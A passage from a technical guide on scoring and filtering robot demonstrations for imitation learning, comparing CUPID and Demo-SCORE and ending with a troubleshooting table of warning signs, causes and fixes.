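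Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. Xu and colleagues made their own version of CUPID and scored the nut demonstrations with three separately trained policies, using about 12 hours of graphics-card time for each. The three rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.31. Keeping the best quarter by average ranking gave a success rate of 62.8%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. Keeping the best three quarters gave 82.0%, and the 95% interval for the gain over the full dataset was −1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Some of the disagreement between rankings may come from their version of CUPID, but it is still a good reason to check the ranking with more than one policy.

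Neither group tested its method on demonstrations from a different body. The box task comes closest because the new weight distribution changed the dynamics and made most demonstrations unreliable, but the arm stayed the same. Both methods also need demonstrated actions in a form the learner can train on, such as gripper positions.

Demo-SCORE also has difficulty with infeasible demonstrations, because the three-joint arm never visits the space beside the books. A classifier trained on the arm's attempts has no data from that space, so its predictions there are unreliable. CUPID does not need the learner to reach that space. If the arm fails because it tries to follow the route around the stack, the influence scores should attribute the failures to demonstrations of that route. However, they would also penalise a hard demonstration that the policy has not yet learned. It makes sense to filter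 with a lenient feasibility score first, then apply CUPID to the remaining demonstrations and use separate trials for the final test.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are near zero | No demonstration is close to feasible; the inverse model is poor at skilled movement; the tolerance is too small | Score skilled recordings of the learner itself. If they also score low, fix the model or widen the tolerance. If they score high, collect other data or use only the goals and object motions |
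| One demonstrator has most of the weight | That body really is the closest; its recordings are longer; the other demonstrators' f-MDP policies need more training | Compare weight per demonstration and per transition, train the other policies for longer, and reserve some weight for routes that only the others show |
| The policy fails only from difficult starts | The score compares returns across different starts; the filter removed most demonstrations from those starts | Compare returns only between similar starts, audit the discarded demonstrations from the difficult ones, and collect more there |
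| Scores change with the random seed | Too little training or too few attempts; one policy has to follow several routes | Train for longer, separate the routes, average the rankings from several runs, and avoid a hard threshold |
| Scores follow the length of the recording | Replay errors build up; failed recordings run until a time limit | Score sections of equal length, and include ranking by length as a rival |
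| The filtered data beats a random subset but not the full dataset | The score works, but the filter discards useful demonstrations | Loosen the threshold or use soft weights |
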